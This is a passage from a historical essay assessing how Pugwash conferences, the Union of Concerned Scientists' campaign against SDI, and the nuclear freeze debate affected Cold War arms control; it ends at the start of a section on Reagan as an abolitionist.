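In 1960 Eaton won the Soviet Union's Lenin Peace Prize, and his office prepared a volume of conference proceedings that described him as the founder of the movement. Russell's wife, Edith, complained, and that June the committee decided to correct the impression by "writing a true history of Pugwash". Rotblat published one in 1962. He traced the conferences from the atomic scientists of 1945 through the manifesto to the first meeting, and presented Eaton as little more than a source of funds. *Pugwash scientists' conferences, Cyrus Eaton and the clash of internationalisms, 1954–1961* treats this history as part of a deliberate effort to separate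 the conferences from Eaton. Much of what later writers knew about Pugwash came from Rotblat, so the episode matters for more than Eaton's reputation.

The break left Rotblat's central office in London short of money for years, and some scientists could not afford to travel to the meetings. The American group estimated in 1963 that it needed $50,000, or about $410,000 in 2019 prices according to Karnofsky (2019), *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*. In most years it operated on roughly half that.

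### How the conferences worked

Pugwash's leaders chose not to make it a mass movement, and Kraft and Sachse call it "avowedly elitist". Nobody could join; a Continuing Committee, which began with five people, decided whom to invite, often on a colleague's recommendation. Someone who attended one year might not be invited the next. By 1967 about 430 scientists had attended at least one conference.

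At their first meeting, the scientists named public education as one of their three aims, with influencing governments and keeping a channel open between scientists. They pursued it mainly by issuing statements and distributing about 850 copies of their proceedings and newsletter, according to *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018). The leaders were wary even of the word "peace", which Western governments associated with Soviet propaganda. Russell saw no conflict between private talks and public protest, and also led Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament. But by the early 1960s the committee had come to see him, Pauling and Leo Szilard as troublesome, for different reasons, and all three became less involved.

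The rules were meant to make frank conversation possible. Participants came as individuals, "representing nobody but ourselves" in Rotblat's words. They could later repeat what they had heard, but not reveal who had said it. A scientist could therefore suggest a compromise without committing his government to it, and drop it if nobody was interested. *Joseph Rotblat* (Underwood, 2009) describes the meetings as "private, but not secret", and the organisers published a statement of findings after each one.

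A conference usually lasted three to five days. Delegates circulated papers in advance and argued about them in full sessions, but the committee also set aside small rooms for unplanned meetings and arranged picnics, concerts and walks. These informal settings mattered more as the conferences grew, because a meeting the size of London's in 1962, with 175 delegates, was too large for a confidential exchange. The committee made working groups a routine part of the programme in 1961, and in 1964 it added study groups on subjects such as European security and biological weapons.

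What participants did after they went home was just as important. Many of them advised their governments on science or arms control, according to the Nobel Prize's *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*. The organisers wanted such people because they could quietly pass ideas to officials they already knew. Rotblat wrote in 1967 that Pugwash let scientists air ideas "before they were taken up officially".

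### From conversation to policy

The case for private talks depends on a chain of five steps:

1. Scientists from rival states meet often enough, and privately enough, to trust one another.
2. They reach a shared understanding of the technical facts, such as what fallout does to the body or how one side might verify the other's promises.
3. This leads them to an idea that neither government has proposed, or persuades one side of an idea it has rejected.
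4. A participant with access takes the idea to officials at home.
5. The government changes its position.

There is good evidence that the scientists trusted each other. The founders were mostly physicists of about the same age who had made their careers in the 1930s, and some had known each other since then. Rotblat and Rabinowitch both became close to Aleksandr Topchiev, a leading member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Kraft and Sachse call the larger claim, that scientists could set aside their national loyalties, a myth, though a useful one because it gave people a reason to come and to keep coming when relations were bad. Delegates took national positions all the time, especially during crises. The Soviet Union had resumed nuclear testing just before the September 1961 conference in Vermont, and Rotblat remembered that this "cast a deep shadow over the gathering".

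The delegates also learned from each other, although they did not all come to agree. By the 1960s the American and Soviet participants started their discussions from nuclear deterrence. Many of the Japanese scientists wanted to abolish the weapons, and some thought that relying on deterrence betrayed the manifesto. Pugwash gave the superpowers a common language for managing nuclear weapons rather than abolishing them, and governments probably found this the most useful thing about it.

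Access to government was uneven at first. Topchiev and the physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, who both sat on the Continuing Committee, belonged to the Soviet elite and had direct links to the Kremlin. Rotblat and Rabinowitch were outsiders whom their own governments distrusted, so they had to rely on better-connected colleagues. This changed around the time of the Moscow conference of 1960, when officials in Washington and London began to think the meetings might be useful and started sending scientific advisers and defence experts. The American participants included Jerome Wiesner, who became President John F. Kennedy's science adviser.

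The timing makes it harder to tell what effect the conferences had. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse trace the origins of Pugwash partly to the thaw that followed Stalin's death in 1953, when Soviet leaders became more willing to let their scientists meet foreigners. Western governments took the conferences seriously only once they had some interest in an agreement. The talks may have helped to bring the two sides together, or they may have flourished because the two sides were already moving closer, or both. The fact that a treaty followed a Pugwash meeting is therefore not enough to show that the meeting mattered.

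### What historians have concluded

The most favourable recent assessment is Rubinson's (2019) survey of the historical literature, *Pugwash literature review*. The historians whom Rubinson surveyed link the conferences above all to the treaties of 1963 and 1972, and people closely involved in both negotiations credited Pugwash directly. Rubinson also suggests that Pugwash's influence on Soviet policy may have peaked in the 1980s, under Mikhail Gorbachev. Karnofsky, whose grant-making organisation, Open Philanthropy, funded the project, thought the survey made a "fairly strong case" for Pugwash's influence on national and international politics, but he had not seen a detailed case study and wanted to learn more. His reservation is sensible because the survey relies heavily on participants' accounts.

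Kraft and Sachse are more cautious. In the introduction to *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy*, a volume they edited that consists mostly of studies of Pugwash in particular countries, they write that historians still have only a "partial understanding" of how it worked across borders, and they describe its influence on policy as a thorny question. In their earlier collection with Nehring, they suggested that Pugwash arguably changed the climate of opinion in which governments made policy, and may also have influenced policy directly. The Italian historian Lodovica Clavarino, reviewing that collection in *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019), observes that its contributors chose, perhaps wisely, not to address Pugwash's impact fully.

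Pugwash's influence is hard to judge, in large part because the records are so thin. It has no central institutional archive, and many of the government papers that might show whether officials acted on its ideas remain classified. The Continuing Committee's minutes are often little more than a list of agenda items, because its members did much of their business by telephone or in quiet conversations at other scientific meetings. Working this way made candid talk possible, but it left historians with little to check. The lack of evidence is a reason for caution about the participants' claims but a poor basis for rejecting them, because successful private diplomacy would leave much the same gaps.

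The best archival evidence comes from the Soviet side. *Unarmed Forces* (1999), by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, is still the main study of how Pugwash affected Soviet policy. It draws on records in Moscow from the Academy of Sciences, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the Foreign Ministry.

### What the participants' testimony can prove

Evangelista singles out one document from the Academy's archive as particularly valuable. In September 1972, Mikhail Millionshchikov, the head of the Soviet Pugwash group, drafted a report to the Academy's leadership on the results of Pugwash's first fifteen years. The superpowers had signed the ABM Treaty four months earlier. Millionshchikov was trying to justify continued state support, so he had a motive to exaggerate, but he was writing for insiders who were better placed than the public to spot an inflated claim. His report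 is good evidence of how the Soviet group defended its work to the people who paid for it, but much weaker evidence that the work changed Soviet decisions.

Later supporters have claimed a great deal. Christiansen and Simonen (2025), in *Dialogue Across Divides*, a sympathetic history based partly on interviews with participants, write that Pugwash helped to lay the groundwork for these agreements:

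- the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963
- the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968
- the ABM Treaty and the first agreement limiting long-range offensive weapons, both of 1972
- the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972
- the INF Treaty of 1987
- the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993

"Laying the groundwork" could mean anything from supplying the central idea of a treaty to introducing two future negotiators. Christiansen and Simonen themselves call the organisation's impact on world politics "modest".

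They give a more specific account of a secret channel during the Vietnam War. In June 1967, three French, three American and two Soviet scientists met in Paris with Rotblat and came up with a formula to stop the war from escalating. Two of the French participants had personal connections to Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese leader, and passed messages between Hanoi and Washington. Their American contact was Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor. The operation was code-named PENNSYLVANIA. Robert McNamara, then US Secretary of Defense, later said these contacts had prepared the way for the Paris negotiations between the United States and North Vietnam.

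This is better evidence than a general tribute because McNamara received the messages and knew what his government did with them, although he later became a regular at Pugwash meetings and may have remembered the episode kindly. The episode shows that a small private meeting could produce a proposal and get it to two governments at war within weeks or months. It shows less about results, since the Paris talks did not open until May 1968 and American troops fought in Vietnam until 1973. The episode also had nothing to do with nuclear weapons, so it supports the claim that the channel worked but does not show that it restrained the arms race.

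In 1995 Pugwash and Rotblat shared the Nobel Peace Prize for trying to reduce the role of nuclear weapons in world politics. The prize confirmed the organisation's standing, but the Nobel committee honoured its efforts and did not assess which treaties had depended on it. Pugwash had also been nominated twice in the 1960s, soon after the test ban, without winning.

Testimony of this kind can show that a conversation took place, who was there, and sometimes where an official first heard an argument. It cannot by itself show that Pugwash made a difference, because a negotiator who learned something there might have learned it a year later from his own staff. Most of the witnesses for Pugwash were also its supporters, so their testimony is weaker evidence than Robert McFarlane's admission that the Reagan White House had feared the freeze campaign, since McFarlane had opposed that campaign.

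### Scientists under state control

Soviet scientists could not attend the Pugwash conferences without official approval, so critics at the time complained that Western delegates who thought they were exchanging views with colleagues might have been listening to the Soviet government. In 1961 a US Senate subcommittee on internal security published a report claiming that communists had exploited the conferences.

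The critics were right that communist states controlled their delegates. The Academy of Sciences and the Communist Party supervised the Soviet delegates, who argued for general disarmament and an end to nuclear tests at the 1960 Moscow conference, as party guidelines required. Chinese and Czechoslovak officials vetted their countries' delegates, briefed them before each meeting and questioned them when they returned. After Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia, the Czechoslovak group begged the Continuing Committee not to discuss the invasion at a meeting in 1969. The committee refused, and the group's participation ended bitterly.

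Pugwash's defenders reply that this closeness to the state made the Soviet members worth talking to. Topchiev and Skobeltsyn had a way to reach the leadership, which an independent Soviet physicist would have lacked even if one had been able to travel. They were also more than messengers. Fabian Lüscher's study of the early Soviet group, *Party, Peers, Publicity*, describes scientists with "overlapping loyalties", who answered to the party but also cared about their standing among foreign colleagues.

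The historian John Krige, another of the reviewers, adds that Western delegates were less independent than they liked to think. Krige thinks Wiesner did not need a briefing because he could be relied on to present the Washington establishment's views. Evangelista points out that the State Department sometimes tried to restrict American scientists too. In the early 1960s, it barred advisers to the government's arms control agency from holding separate talks with Soviet scientists through Pugwash.

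The defenders' reply shows only that Soviet leaders could have heard something new from their scientists, and China's case is a reason not to assume that they did. The Chinese government also trusted its delegates, who attended until 1964, the year China tested its first bomb. The historian Gordon Barrett argues that Beijing used their attendance to hide its nuclear ambitions and improve its image abroad. Krige objects that Barrett has no evidence that the other participants were fooled, but there is no sign that anything the Chinese delegates heard slowed the weapons programme.

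To show that private talks changed Soviet policy, a historian needs a case in which Soviet scientists changed their minds at a meeting and then persuaded their government to adopt their new view. The most promising case is missile defence. Evangelista notes that the Soviet participants did not at first accept the American argument for limiting it, and that their American colleagues worked hard to convince them.

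## The Union of Concerned Scientists and the case for experts arguing in public

The physicists who founded the Union of Concerned Scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1969 wanted to argue before Congress, the press and the public, whereas Pugwash participants tried to persuade officials in private. Their best-known campaign over weapons was against Reagan's missile shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). They later calculated that their first estimate of the shield's size was eight times too high. Their main conclusion still held, but Congress kept funding the programme.

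### The fourth of March

In late 1968 two physics graduate students at MIT, Joel Feigenbaum and Allen Chodos, drafted a protest against American foreign policy and the military's use of university research. They showed it to Kurt Gottfried, a Cornell physicist who was visiting for the year. According to EBSCO's *Union of Concerned Scientists Is Founded*, the students wanted a research strike, and Gottfried reworked their text into a form he thought "might be acceptable to the more senior faculty". He took it to two of them, Herman Feshbach and Francis Low, and a large number of faculty and students soon signed. Gottfried attributed this to timing. The Vietnam War was going badly, President Lyndon Johnson had decided to deploy an anti-ballistic missile system, and Richard Nixon had just won the presidency.

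Students at MIT wanted to be more radical than the professors, and the two groups split. The students formed the Science Action Coordinating Committee, and the faculty formed the Union of Concerned Scientists. The groups still worked together to plan 4 March 1969, when they asked people to stop their normal research and teaching for the day and discuss what science was for. About 30 other universities held similar events. The physicist David Wright, who later worked for the Union, recalls in its *The Seeds of Science Advocacy* (2019) that a New York Times headline about a "research strike" had already divided the campus. Some professors defended military research, and others thought scientists should stay out of politics.

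The organisers handed out *Beyond March 4* (Gottfried, 1969), a statement of what should come next. It argued that technology was eroding democracy. Governments now routinely made decisions that could kill a large part of humanity, but voters could not examine those decisions because many were secret and the rest were too technical. Congress had largely given up trying, so power had passed to the administration and the military. Scientists could help correct this, but only if they entered politics. Gottfried assumed that the existing political system could cope if people had better information, so his proposal was much less radical than a strike. He named three threats to work on: the nuclear arms race, climate and environmental changes caused by pollution, and, in the longer term, genetic manipulation.

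### Reactors, then weapons again

The Union's first two papers dealt with missile defence and with chemical and biological weapons. Gottfried then returned to Cornell and others to their classes, and the group might have faded away if Henry Kendall, an MIT physicist, had not become interested in nuclear power plant safety. In the mid-1970s Kendall and a colleague, Dan Ford, used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain documents showing that the Atomic Energy Commission had covered up technical failures. Until then, reporters had had no way to challenge the government's assurances. According to EBSCO, the press investigations that followed led to tighter regulation.

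By 1984 the Union was campaigning on weapons again, and Time's *A panel shoots down Star Wars* described it as a supporter of the nuclear freeze. In the mid to late 1980s it spent as much as three-quarters of its budget on arms control.

Kendall at first assumed that officials would act once someone explained the facts to them. Wright says that scientists new to politics often make this mistake, and that the Union avoided it by pairing its analysts with people whose job was to reach Congress, journalists and the public. The analysts wrote a technical report, testified about it and held press conferences, and the members pressured their representatives.

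Anyone could join the Union, which eventually had more than 100,000 members. About a fifth of them were physical scientists, and critics complained that the Union's name was misleading. Kendall answered that it had always been open about who its supporters were and that it circulated its statements among scientists before publishing them. John Marburger, science adviser to President George W. Bush and a frequent target of the Union, made a more serious objection. In remarks quoted in Physics Today's *In profile* (2009), he doubted that an advocacy organisation could ever be entirely science-based. The dispute over SDI is a good test of his point.

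### How many satellites?

In March 1984, a year after Reagan announced SDI in a televised speech, the Union published *Space-Based Missile Defense*, a report by a panel that Gottfried and Kendall chaired. The panel included Hans Bethe, who had led the Manhattan Project's theoretical division, and Richard Garwin of IBM, who had long advised the government on weapons. The report concluded that a total defence of American society was "unattainable" if the Soviet Union exploited the weaknesses of the proposed systems.

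The panel concentrated on the boost phase, the first few minutes of a missile's flight, when its engines are still burning. The flame makes the missile easy to find, and all its warheads are still on board. Afterwards, one large missile can release ten warheads hidden among scores of decoys. A shield for cities would therefore have to destroy most Soviet missiles during the boost phase, and because the Earth is round, it would have to attack them from space.

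Bethe, Garwin and colleagues (1984) explained the arithmetic to readers of Scientific American in *Space-based Ballistic Missile Defense*. Suppose that an orbiting mirror, reflecting a beam from a laser on the ground, takes five seconds to destroy a missile and that the defence has 100 seconds. One mirror can then destroy 20 missiles, so 70 mirrors could stop all 1,400 Soviet land-based missiles. But those 70 must be within range when the attack comes. A satellite in low orbit passes close to any given missile field only twice a day, so most of the fleet will be somewhere else. On these assumptions, they estimated that the defender would have to pay for about 400 mirrors in total.

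The figure was about 300 for satellites that carried their own lasers. Each would need a 25-megawatt laser and a mirror ten metres across, and would take seven seconds to destroy a missile 3,000 kilometres away. The Pentagon then hoped to demonstrate a two-megawatt laser by 1987.

Seven months earlier the Union's figure had been 2,400. Robert Jastrow, the physicist who had founded NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, attacked it in the magazine Commentary in December 1984. His article and the replies to it are in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Strategic Defense Initiative II (6 of 6)* (2025), a folder of White House files. Jastrow explained that the panel had treated all the Soviet missiles as if they stood in one spot, when they were spread along an arc of 5,000 miles, which puts more of the satellites within reach of a target. Correcting this brought the number down to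 800. The panel had also overlooked that a satellite close to its target can destroy it faster and move on to the next, and correcting that brought the number down to 300.

| Estimate | Laser satellites needed |
|---|---|
| The Union's first report, March 1984 | 2,400 |
| The Union's testimony to Congress, 1984 | 800 |
| The Union's book and article, autumn 1984 | 300 |
| Ashton Carter's report for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, April 1984 | 160 |
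| Livermore weapons laboratory, as cited by Jastrow | 90, or perhaps 45 |

The panel had made a worse mistake about another weapon, a beam of fast-moving atoms. It calculated that the machine to produce the beam would weigh 40,000 tons, far too heavy to put in orbit. The panel had assumed that the beam would be widened inside the machine, but it could be widened after it left, and Jastrow gave the correct weight as 25 tons.

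Jastrow argued, without accusing the panel of lying, that a physicist rechecks a surprising result but moves on from an expected one. The panel already believed that missile defences would make nuclear war more likely, so a result that made the defences look hopeless surprised no one. This plausibly explains how such distinguished people could have published the figure of 2,400. Jastrow also claimed that every error made SDI look worse, but the Union's revisions did not all favour SDI. It raised its estimate of the cost of power plants for the ground-based lasers from $40 billion in March to more than $100 billion by October.

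### Whether the conclusion survived

Bethe, Garwin, Gottfried, Kendall and two colleagues replied in March 1985. They admitted both errors and said they had corrected them publicly within five weeks, at a Senate hearing. Jastrow had accused Garwin of hiding the size of the second error at the hearing. The six pointed out that Garwin had written in his testimony that the correction saved "a great deal of weight", and that a stenographer had dropped a line. They also said the 25-ton figure covered only part of the weapon and left out much heavier magnets.

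Their main argument was that the number of satellites did not settle the matter, and they used their opponents' figures to show it. A Livermore physicist had calculated that 120 lasers could stop 1,400 missiles launched from one place if they had 150 seconds to do it. Suppose that the Soviet Union added 3,000 small missiles in a single cluster, with engines that burned out so quickly that the lasers had only 40 seconds. The number of extra lasers would be:

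120 × (3,000 ÷ 1,400) × (150 ÷ 40) ≈ 964

Jastrow had put the cost of each satellite at a billion dollars or more. The United States would therefore have to spend nearly $1 trillion to counter missiles that the Union expected to cost about $50 billion. Even if the estimate were wrong by a factor of ten, the attacker would still spend less than the defender.

Jastrow had relied on a different rule, that the number of satellites rises only with the square root of the number of missiles, so four times as many missiles would require only twice as many satellites. The Union replied that this rule failed when the new missiles stood close together, which is how a government building them to defeat a shield would place them. Carter, who had no connection with the Union's report, also rejected the rule. He called the size of the satellite fleet "a relatively insignificant issue".

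The weakest part of the Union's calculation is its reliance on fast-burning missiles, which did not exist. But a study for the Pentagon's own panel had found that a faster burn would reduce a missile's payload by at most 20 per cent. The other main objection, that satellites are easy to destroy, did not depend on what missiles the Soviets might build. Even Edward Teller, one of SDI's strongest supporters, had said that lasers in space would be terribly expensive and that an enemy could destroy them before attacking.

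So the conclusion still held, because it depended more on cheap Soviet countermeasures and fragile satellites than on the number 2,400. The Union was less convincing when it said that its errors had "hardly any bearing" on its case. Its report had listed the need for thousands of battle stations as its first finding, and months after the correction, a magazine of the American Association for the Advancement of Science was still printing the figure of 2,400. Supporters of SDI made good use of the mistake. According to Phyllis Schlafly's hostile column *The Politics of Some Scientists*, someone at the Pentagon charted the falling estimates and SDI advocates called the result "the Garwin curve".

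Donald Kerr, the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, gave senators a fairer verdict at the 1984 hearing. He said the Union had been "totally in error" on at least one point but had done the country a service by raising the problems of command, countermeasures and vulnerability. He had no reason to flatter the Union, so his testimony carries more weight than praise from its supporters.

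A better-placed group, the American Physical Society's panel on lasers and particle beams, reported in 1987. The Society is the main professional body for physicists. According to The Scientist's *Physicists Question SDI Weapons*, the panel found that there had been too little progress to judge whether such weapons could ever work as part of SDI. This supports the Union's view that the technology was immature, but the panel did not call a defence unattainable.

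This panel made a mistake too. Critics including Frederick Seitz, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, said it had exaggerated how much chemical lasers needed to improve, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Scientists Uncover Serious Errors in Controversial Study on SDI*. One panel member admitted to Physics Today that they had corrected a chapter but forgotten to change the matching conclusion. Even the corrected conclusion, that the lasers needed to be 20 times more powerful, left a long way to go. In the same year a report from Livermore, where some of the Union's fiercest critics worked, found that the simpler interceptors the administration wanted to deploy in the 1990s would not provide an effective shield against a Soviet attack, according to a press clipping in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library (2025).

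### The boycott

Other physicists decided to refuse the money. Wright, then a graduate student at Cornell, and his friends noticed that SDI officials were offering universities research grants partly so they could say the country's best scientists were working on the project. With colleagues at the University of Illinois, they wrote a pledge "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", which Physics Today printed in July 1985. The Union ran a separate appeal against space weapons, which more than 700 scientists, including 54 Nobel laureates, had signed by May 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times' *700 Scientists Call for End to Research on ‘Star Wars’* (1985).

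By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed the pledge, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. They included majorities in 59 physics departments. In the top 20 physics departments, 57 per cent of the faculty had signed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*. John Kogut, an Illinois organiser, later put the total at nearly 7,000 people in more than 110 departments (Kogut, in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*), but he included computer science, chemistry and other fields as well as physics.

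The pledge did not leave SDI short of researchers. Officials said they had received 3,000 unsolicited proposals from universities and could fund only a tenth of them. They added that most signers worked in fields SDI did not need. Engineers were keener on SDI work than physicists, even at Cornell, where the electrical engineer J. R. Shealy used SDI money to grow semiconductor crystals (Charles, in *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus*). Some sceptics of SDI also disliked the boycott. Jack Ruina, who had deep concerns about the programme's goals, urged "extreme caution" about pressing colleagues to join (Ruina, in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*).

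The pledge worked better as a statement of opinion, because after thousands of physicists had signed it, officials could no longer plausibly claim that the profession supported them. People who sign petitions are not a fair sample, so the Union paid a polling firm to interview 549 physicists chosen at random from the American Physical Society's members. The physicists called SDI a step in the wrong direction by 54 per cent to 29. They also favoured basic laboratory research on missile defence by 77 per cent to 21, so most wanted a smaller programme rather than an end to the research.

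The public was harder to convince. In January 1985, ten months after the Union's first report, a CBS News/New York Times poll found that 62 per cent of Americans thought a missile shield could work and 23 per cent thought it could not. By November the figures were 58 and 27 per cent. Most physicists sided with the Union, but some eminent scientists, including Seitz and Teller, backed the administration, so voters who could not follow the physics saw famous scientists disagreeing.

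### What the Union changed

Congress never gave the administration all the money it asked for. Physics Today's *SDI*, published in January 1987, compared the sums with what the Pentagon had planned to spend on missile defence before Reagan's speech.

| Fiscal year | Planned before the speech | Requested for SDI | Approved by Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $1.7 billion | $2.0 billion | $1.6 billion |
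| 1986 | $2.1 billion | $4.0 billion | $3.1 billion |
| 1987 | $2.5 billion | $5.4 billion | $3.5 billion |

Congress cut the SDI request by 19 per cent in the first year and 35 per cent in the third. But spending more than doubled, and in 1987 it was about $1 billion above the old plan. If the Union aimed to hold SDI to a modest research programme, it had not succeeded by then.

The cuts changed the programme. By early 1987 the SDI office had shelved space-based lasers, the main subject of the argument with Jastrow. By October 1988 it was planning a first phase built around ground-based interceptors and small rockets in orbiting "garages", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panels Skeptical of $46-Billion Cut in Early Phase of ‘Star Wars’*. EBSCO records that both sides claimed victory as SDI shrank from an enormous deployment to a small research programme, which later governments revived.

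It is hard to say how much of this the Union caused. Money was tight, and some conservatives also wanted to drop the exotic weapons so that something simpler could be deployed sooner. The best sign of the critics' influence is the language officials and senators began to use. Paul Nitze, the State Department's veteran arms control expert, said a defence must be able to survive an attack and cost less to expand than the Soviet Union would spend to overcome it. These tests closely match the Union's two main objections, although Nitze may have arrived at them independently. In May 1986, 49 senators, nine of them Republicans, complained in a letter that SDI's budget had grown faster than its technology. Politicians without technical training could safely make that complaint because well-known physicists had been making it in public for two years.

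The Union also worked on an issue where the mass movement was weak. Santese (2023), in *The SDI*, found that the leaders of the freeze campaign added SDI to their leaflets but organised no public events specifically against it in 1983, because they thought it was hard to rouse people against a research project. That left the argument mainly to experts and politicians. Without the Union and its allies, Congress would still have heard from Carter and other government advisers, but would probably have faced much less pressure to act on their advice.

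Even a missile shield that would never work could worry Soviet leaders, so the physicists' calculations could not disprove the claim that SDI made Moscow more willing to negotiate. By January 1987 even Physics Today, which gave the technical objections plenty of space, was crediting SDI with bringing Mikhail Gorbachev to the negotiating table.

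## The case that military strength and leaders, not protest, ended the arms race

The claim that SDI led Gorbachev to negotiate is part of a larger argument that the protesters misunderstood the arms race and did nothing to end it. People who argue this often treat three claims as one: that a freeze would have been bad policy, that American military strength forced the Soviet Union to make concessions, and that Reagan wanted to abolish nuclear weapons long before anyone marched against him. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, even if the freeze was a bad idea, the campaign for it could still have pushed Reagan into negotiating.

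### Would a freeze have favoured the Soviet Union?

Reagan (1983) made his fullest case against the freeze in a speech in Los Angeles on 31 March, while the House was considering its freeze resolution. He argued that a freeze would hurt the United States more because its weapons were older. Three-quarters of Soviet long-range warheads were on missiles, submarines or bombers no more than five years old, while three-quarters of American ones were on systems at least 15 years old. The White House also argued, in briefing slides held in the Reagan Library, that a freeze would make a conventional war more likely, because Soviet doctrine envisaged crushing NATO within days and nuclear forces helped to deter such an attack.

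Supporters of the freeze defended Forsberg's view that the two sides were roughly equal. The National Academies, which set out both cases in 1985, record that the Soviet Union had more and larger land-based missiles, while the United States had more warheads in total, many more long-range bombers, and a lead in small, accurate cruise missiles. Supporters also said that crews could keep existing weapons working for decades by replacing parts. They were right about the B-52 bomber. Reagan joked that it was older than many of its pilots, but the Air Force was still flying it in the 2020s.

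A stronger objection, which applied whichever side was ahead, was that Forsberg's freeze did not cover air defences or anti-submarine forces. The Soviet Union could have kept improving its defences while American bombers and submarine-launched missiles stayed the same. Even some critics who rejected Reagan's claim of Soviet superiority worried about this. Supporters answered that no Soviet programme yet threatened American submarines and that better jamming would get the bombers through. This was reasonable for the next few years but less reassuring for a freeze with no end date. The House addressed this in its 1983 resolution by including air defences and threats to submarines, which made an agreement harder to negotiate and check.

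The two sides also disagreed about whether newer weapons were more dangerous. Reason magazine's *Nuclear Freeze?* (1982) objected that a freeze would stop the replacement of large, inaccurate warheads with smaller, more accurate ones. Forsberg wanted to stop that replacement. Both had a point, since better accuracy lets a country use smaller explosions but also makes a first strike more tempting.

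### Whether a freeze would have prevented cuts

Reagan's main objection was about bargaining. He asked why Soviet leaders would negotiate reductions once they had "already achieved a freeze in a position of advantage". The columnist Charles Krauthammer made the same argument in an essay that Partisan Review (1986) discusses. He called the freeze a sentiment and not a plan, and said it would remove any leverage the United States had to bring about real cuts. (He also called it "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity", a phrase that Rothman (2026), in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, has since turned on AI campaigners.)

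The best evidence for this objection is the dispute over missiles in Europe. In 1979 NATO decided to deploy 108 Pershing II missiles and 464 cruise missiles in Western Europe unless the Soviet Union agreed to limit its new SS-20s. By March 1983 the Soviet Union had 351 SS-20s, each with three warheads, and NATO had deployed none of these missiles. A freeze at that point would have stopped NATO's deployment and left the SS-20s in place. The Washington Times (2004) made this argument against John Kerry, who had backed the freeze in the 1980s. NATO went ahead, and in 1987 the two superpowers agreed to eliminate both sets of missiles.

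Freeze supporters wanted negotiated reductions to follow, but a freeze would not have obliged Moscow to agree to any. The SALT II treaty, which Forsberg thought was weak, at least required some Soviet cuts. Soviet leaders also showed that they liked stopping where things stood. In February 1981 they proposed a moratorium on new medium-range missiles in Europe, and in October 1983 they submitted a proposal for a comprehensive freeze to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 84 votes to 19. Freeze supporters took the Soviet proposal as a sign that a freeze was negotiable, while the administration dismissed it as propaganda.

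The positions were reversed in 1964, when the United States proposed freezing the number and characteristics of long-range weapons and the Soviet Union refused because it did not want to be stuck in second place. Each government evidently preferred a freeze when it was not trying to catch up. The bargaining objection is therefore strong for the European missiles, but it cannot show that Gorbachev would have kept the SS-20s if NATO had deployed nothing.

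### Whether anyone could check

Administration officials said nobody could verify a complete freeze. They argued that even very intrusive inspections would give the United States little confidence that the Soviet Union had stopped making warheads. They expected similar trouble with small missiles and with aircraft that can carry either nuclear or conventional bombs.

Supporters replied that a total ban is easier to check than a limit. Under a limit, inspectors must count what a factory produces and argue over which weapons qualify, whereas under a ban any production is a violation. A country that builds a new weapon in secret must also train crews, guard the weapon and set up a chain of command, which gives the other side several chances to notice. American intelligence already watched the large Soviet plants that made bomb material. Since each side had 20,000 to 30,000 warheads, a few hidden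 ones would hardly matter. The Federation of American Scientists' *Verifying a Model Freeze* added that Soviet leaders would have a powerful reason to comply, because the United States would answer cheating by returning to the arms race "with a vengeance".

These replies work well for bomb material and missile tests. They are much weaker for aircraft and cruise missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, which supporters themselves suggested leaving out if no other solution worked. Some analysts who had defended earlier treaties as verifiable shared the administration's doubts and expected the inspection rules to take a very long time to negotiate. But the administration had not settled the rules for its own proposed reductions either, even though the reductions would have been easier to verify than a freeze. The difficulty of verification was a good argument against a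 quick, all-inclusive freeze, but it gave little reason to think that Reagan's alternative was ready.

### Peace through strength

The second claim is that the American government ended the arms race through military strength. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush said that the government had ignored "the nuclear freeze crowd" and chosen "peace through strength", and that "it worked". A Boston Review article that argues the opposite quotes him and says the Cold War historian John Lewis Gaddis takes a similarly triumphalist tone.

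Reagan had argued in his Los Angeles speech that Soviet leaders would reduce their arsenal only if they thought it absolutely necessary, and that they would think so only if they saw the West was determined to modernise its forces. If they thought public pressure was about to weaken the American position, they would wait for better terms. On this view the freeze campaign did harm, because it gave Moscow a reason to hold out. Reagan quoted Harold Brown, Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, as saying that the freeze put pressure on the United States "but not on the Soviet Union", where no comparable movement could exist.

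Peterson (2011), in *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?*, records that the Reagan administration planned to raise the defence budget from $162 billion in 1981 to $343 billion in 1986. Krauthammer, in *Reagan's critics fumbling to save face*, a column written after Reagan's death in 2004, argued that Reagan faced the Soviets down over the European missiles despite enormous demonstrations. He also argued that the combined pressure of the military build-up, SDI, Reagan's hard line on nuclear weapons and his support for anti-communist guerrillas eventually brought down the Soviet empire.

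Krauthammer's argument covers two outcomes, the 1987 treaty and the Soviet collapse in 1991. A policy that helped cause the collapse does not necessarily explain why Soviet leaders signed the treaty, when their state was still intact. What happened to the missiles in Europe is much better evidence that strength produced arms reductions, because NATO deployed missiles and the Soviet Union then agreed to a deal that removed its own.

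Reagan's early evidence that strength worked was thin. In March 1983 he said that Soviet negotiators had accepted the principle of reducing long-range weapons, and he credited American resolve. But the Soviets had already accepted some reductions in SALT II, which Carter signed in 1979. Peterson points out that the military build-up began under Carter, who also agreed to the NATO missile plan. This does little to weaken the claim that strength worked, but it makes Reagan less essential to it.

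Several senior Soviet figures, including Gorbachev and his adviser Anatoly Chernyaev, later denied that American military power had intimidated them. They had an obvious reason to deny it, and former Reagan officials had a reason to claim it, so records from the time are better evidence than either side's recollections.

### Reagan the abolitionist

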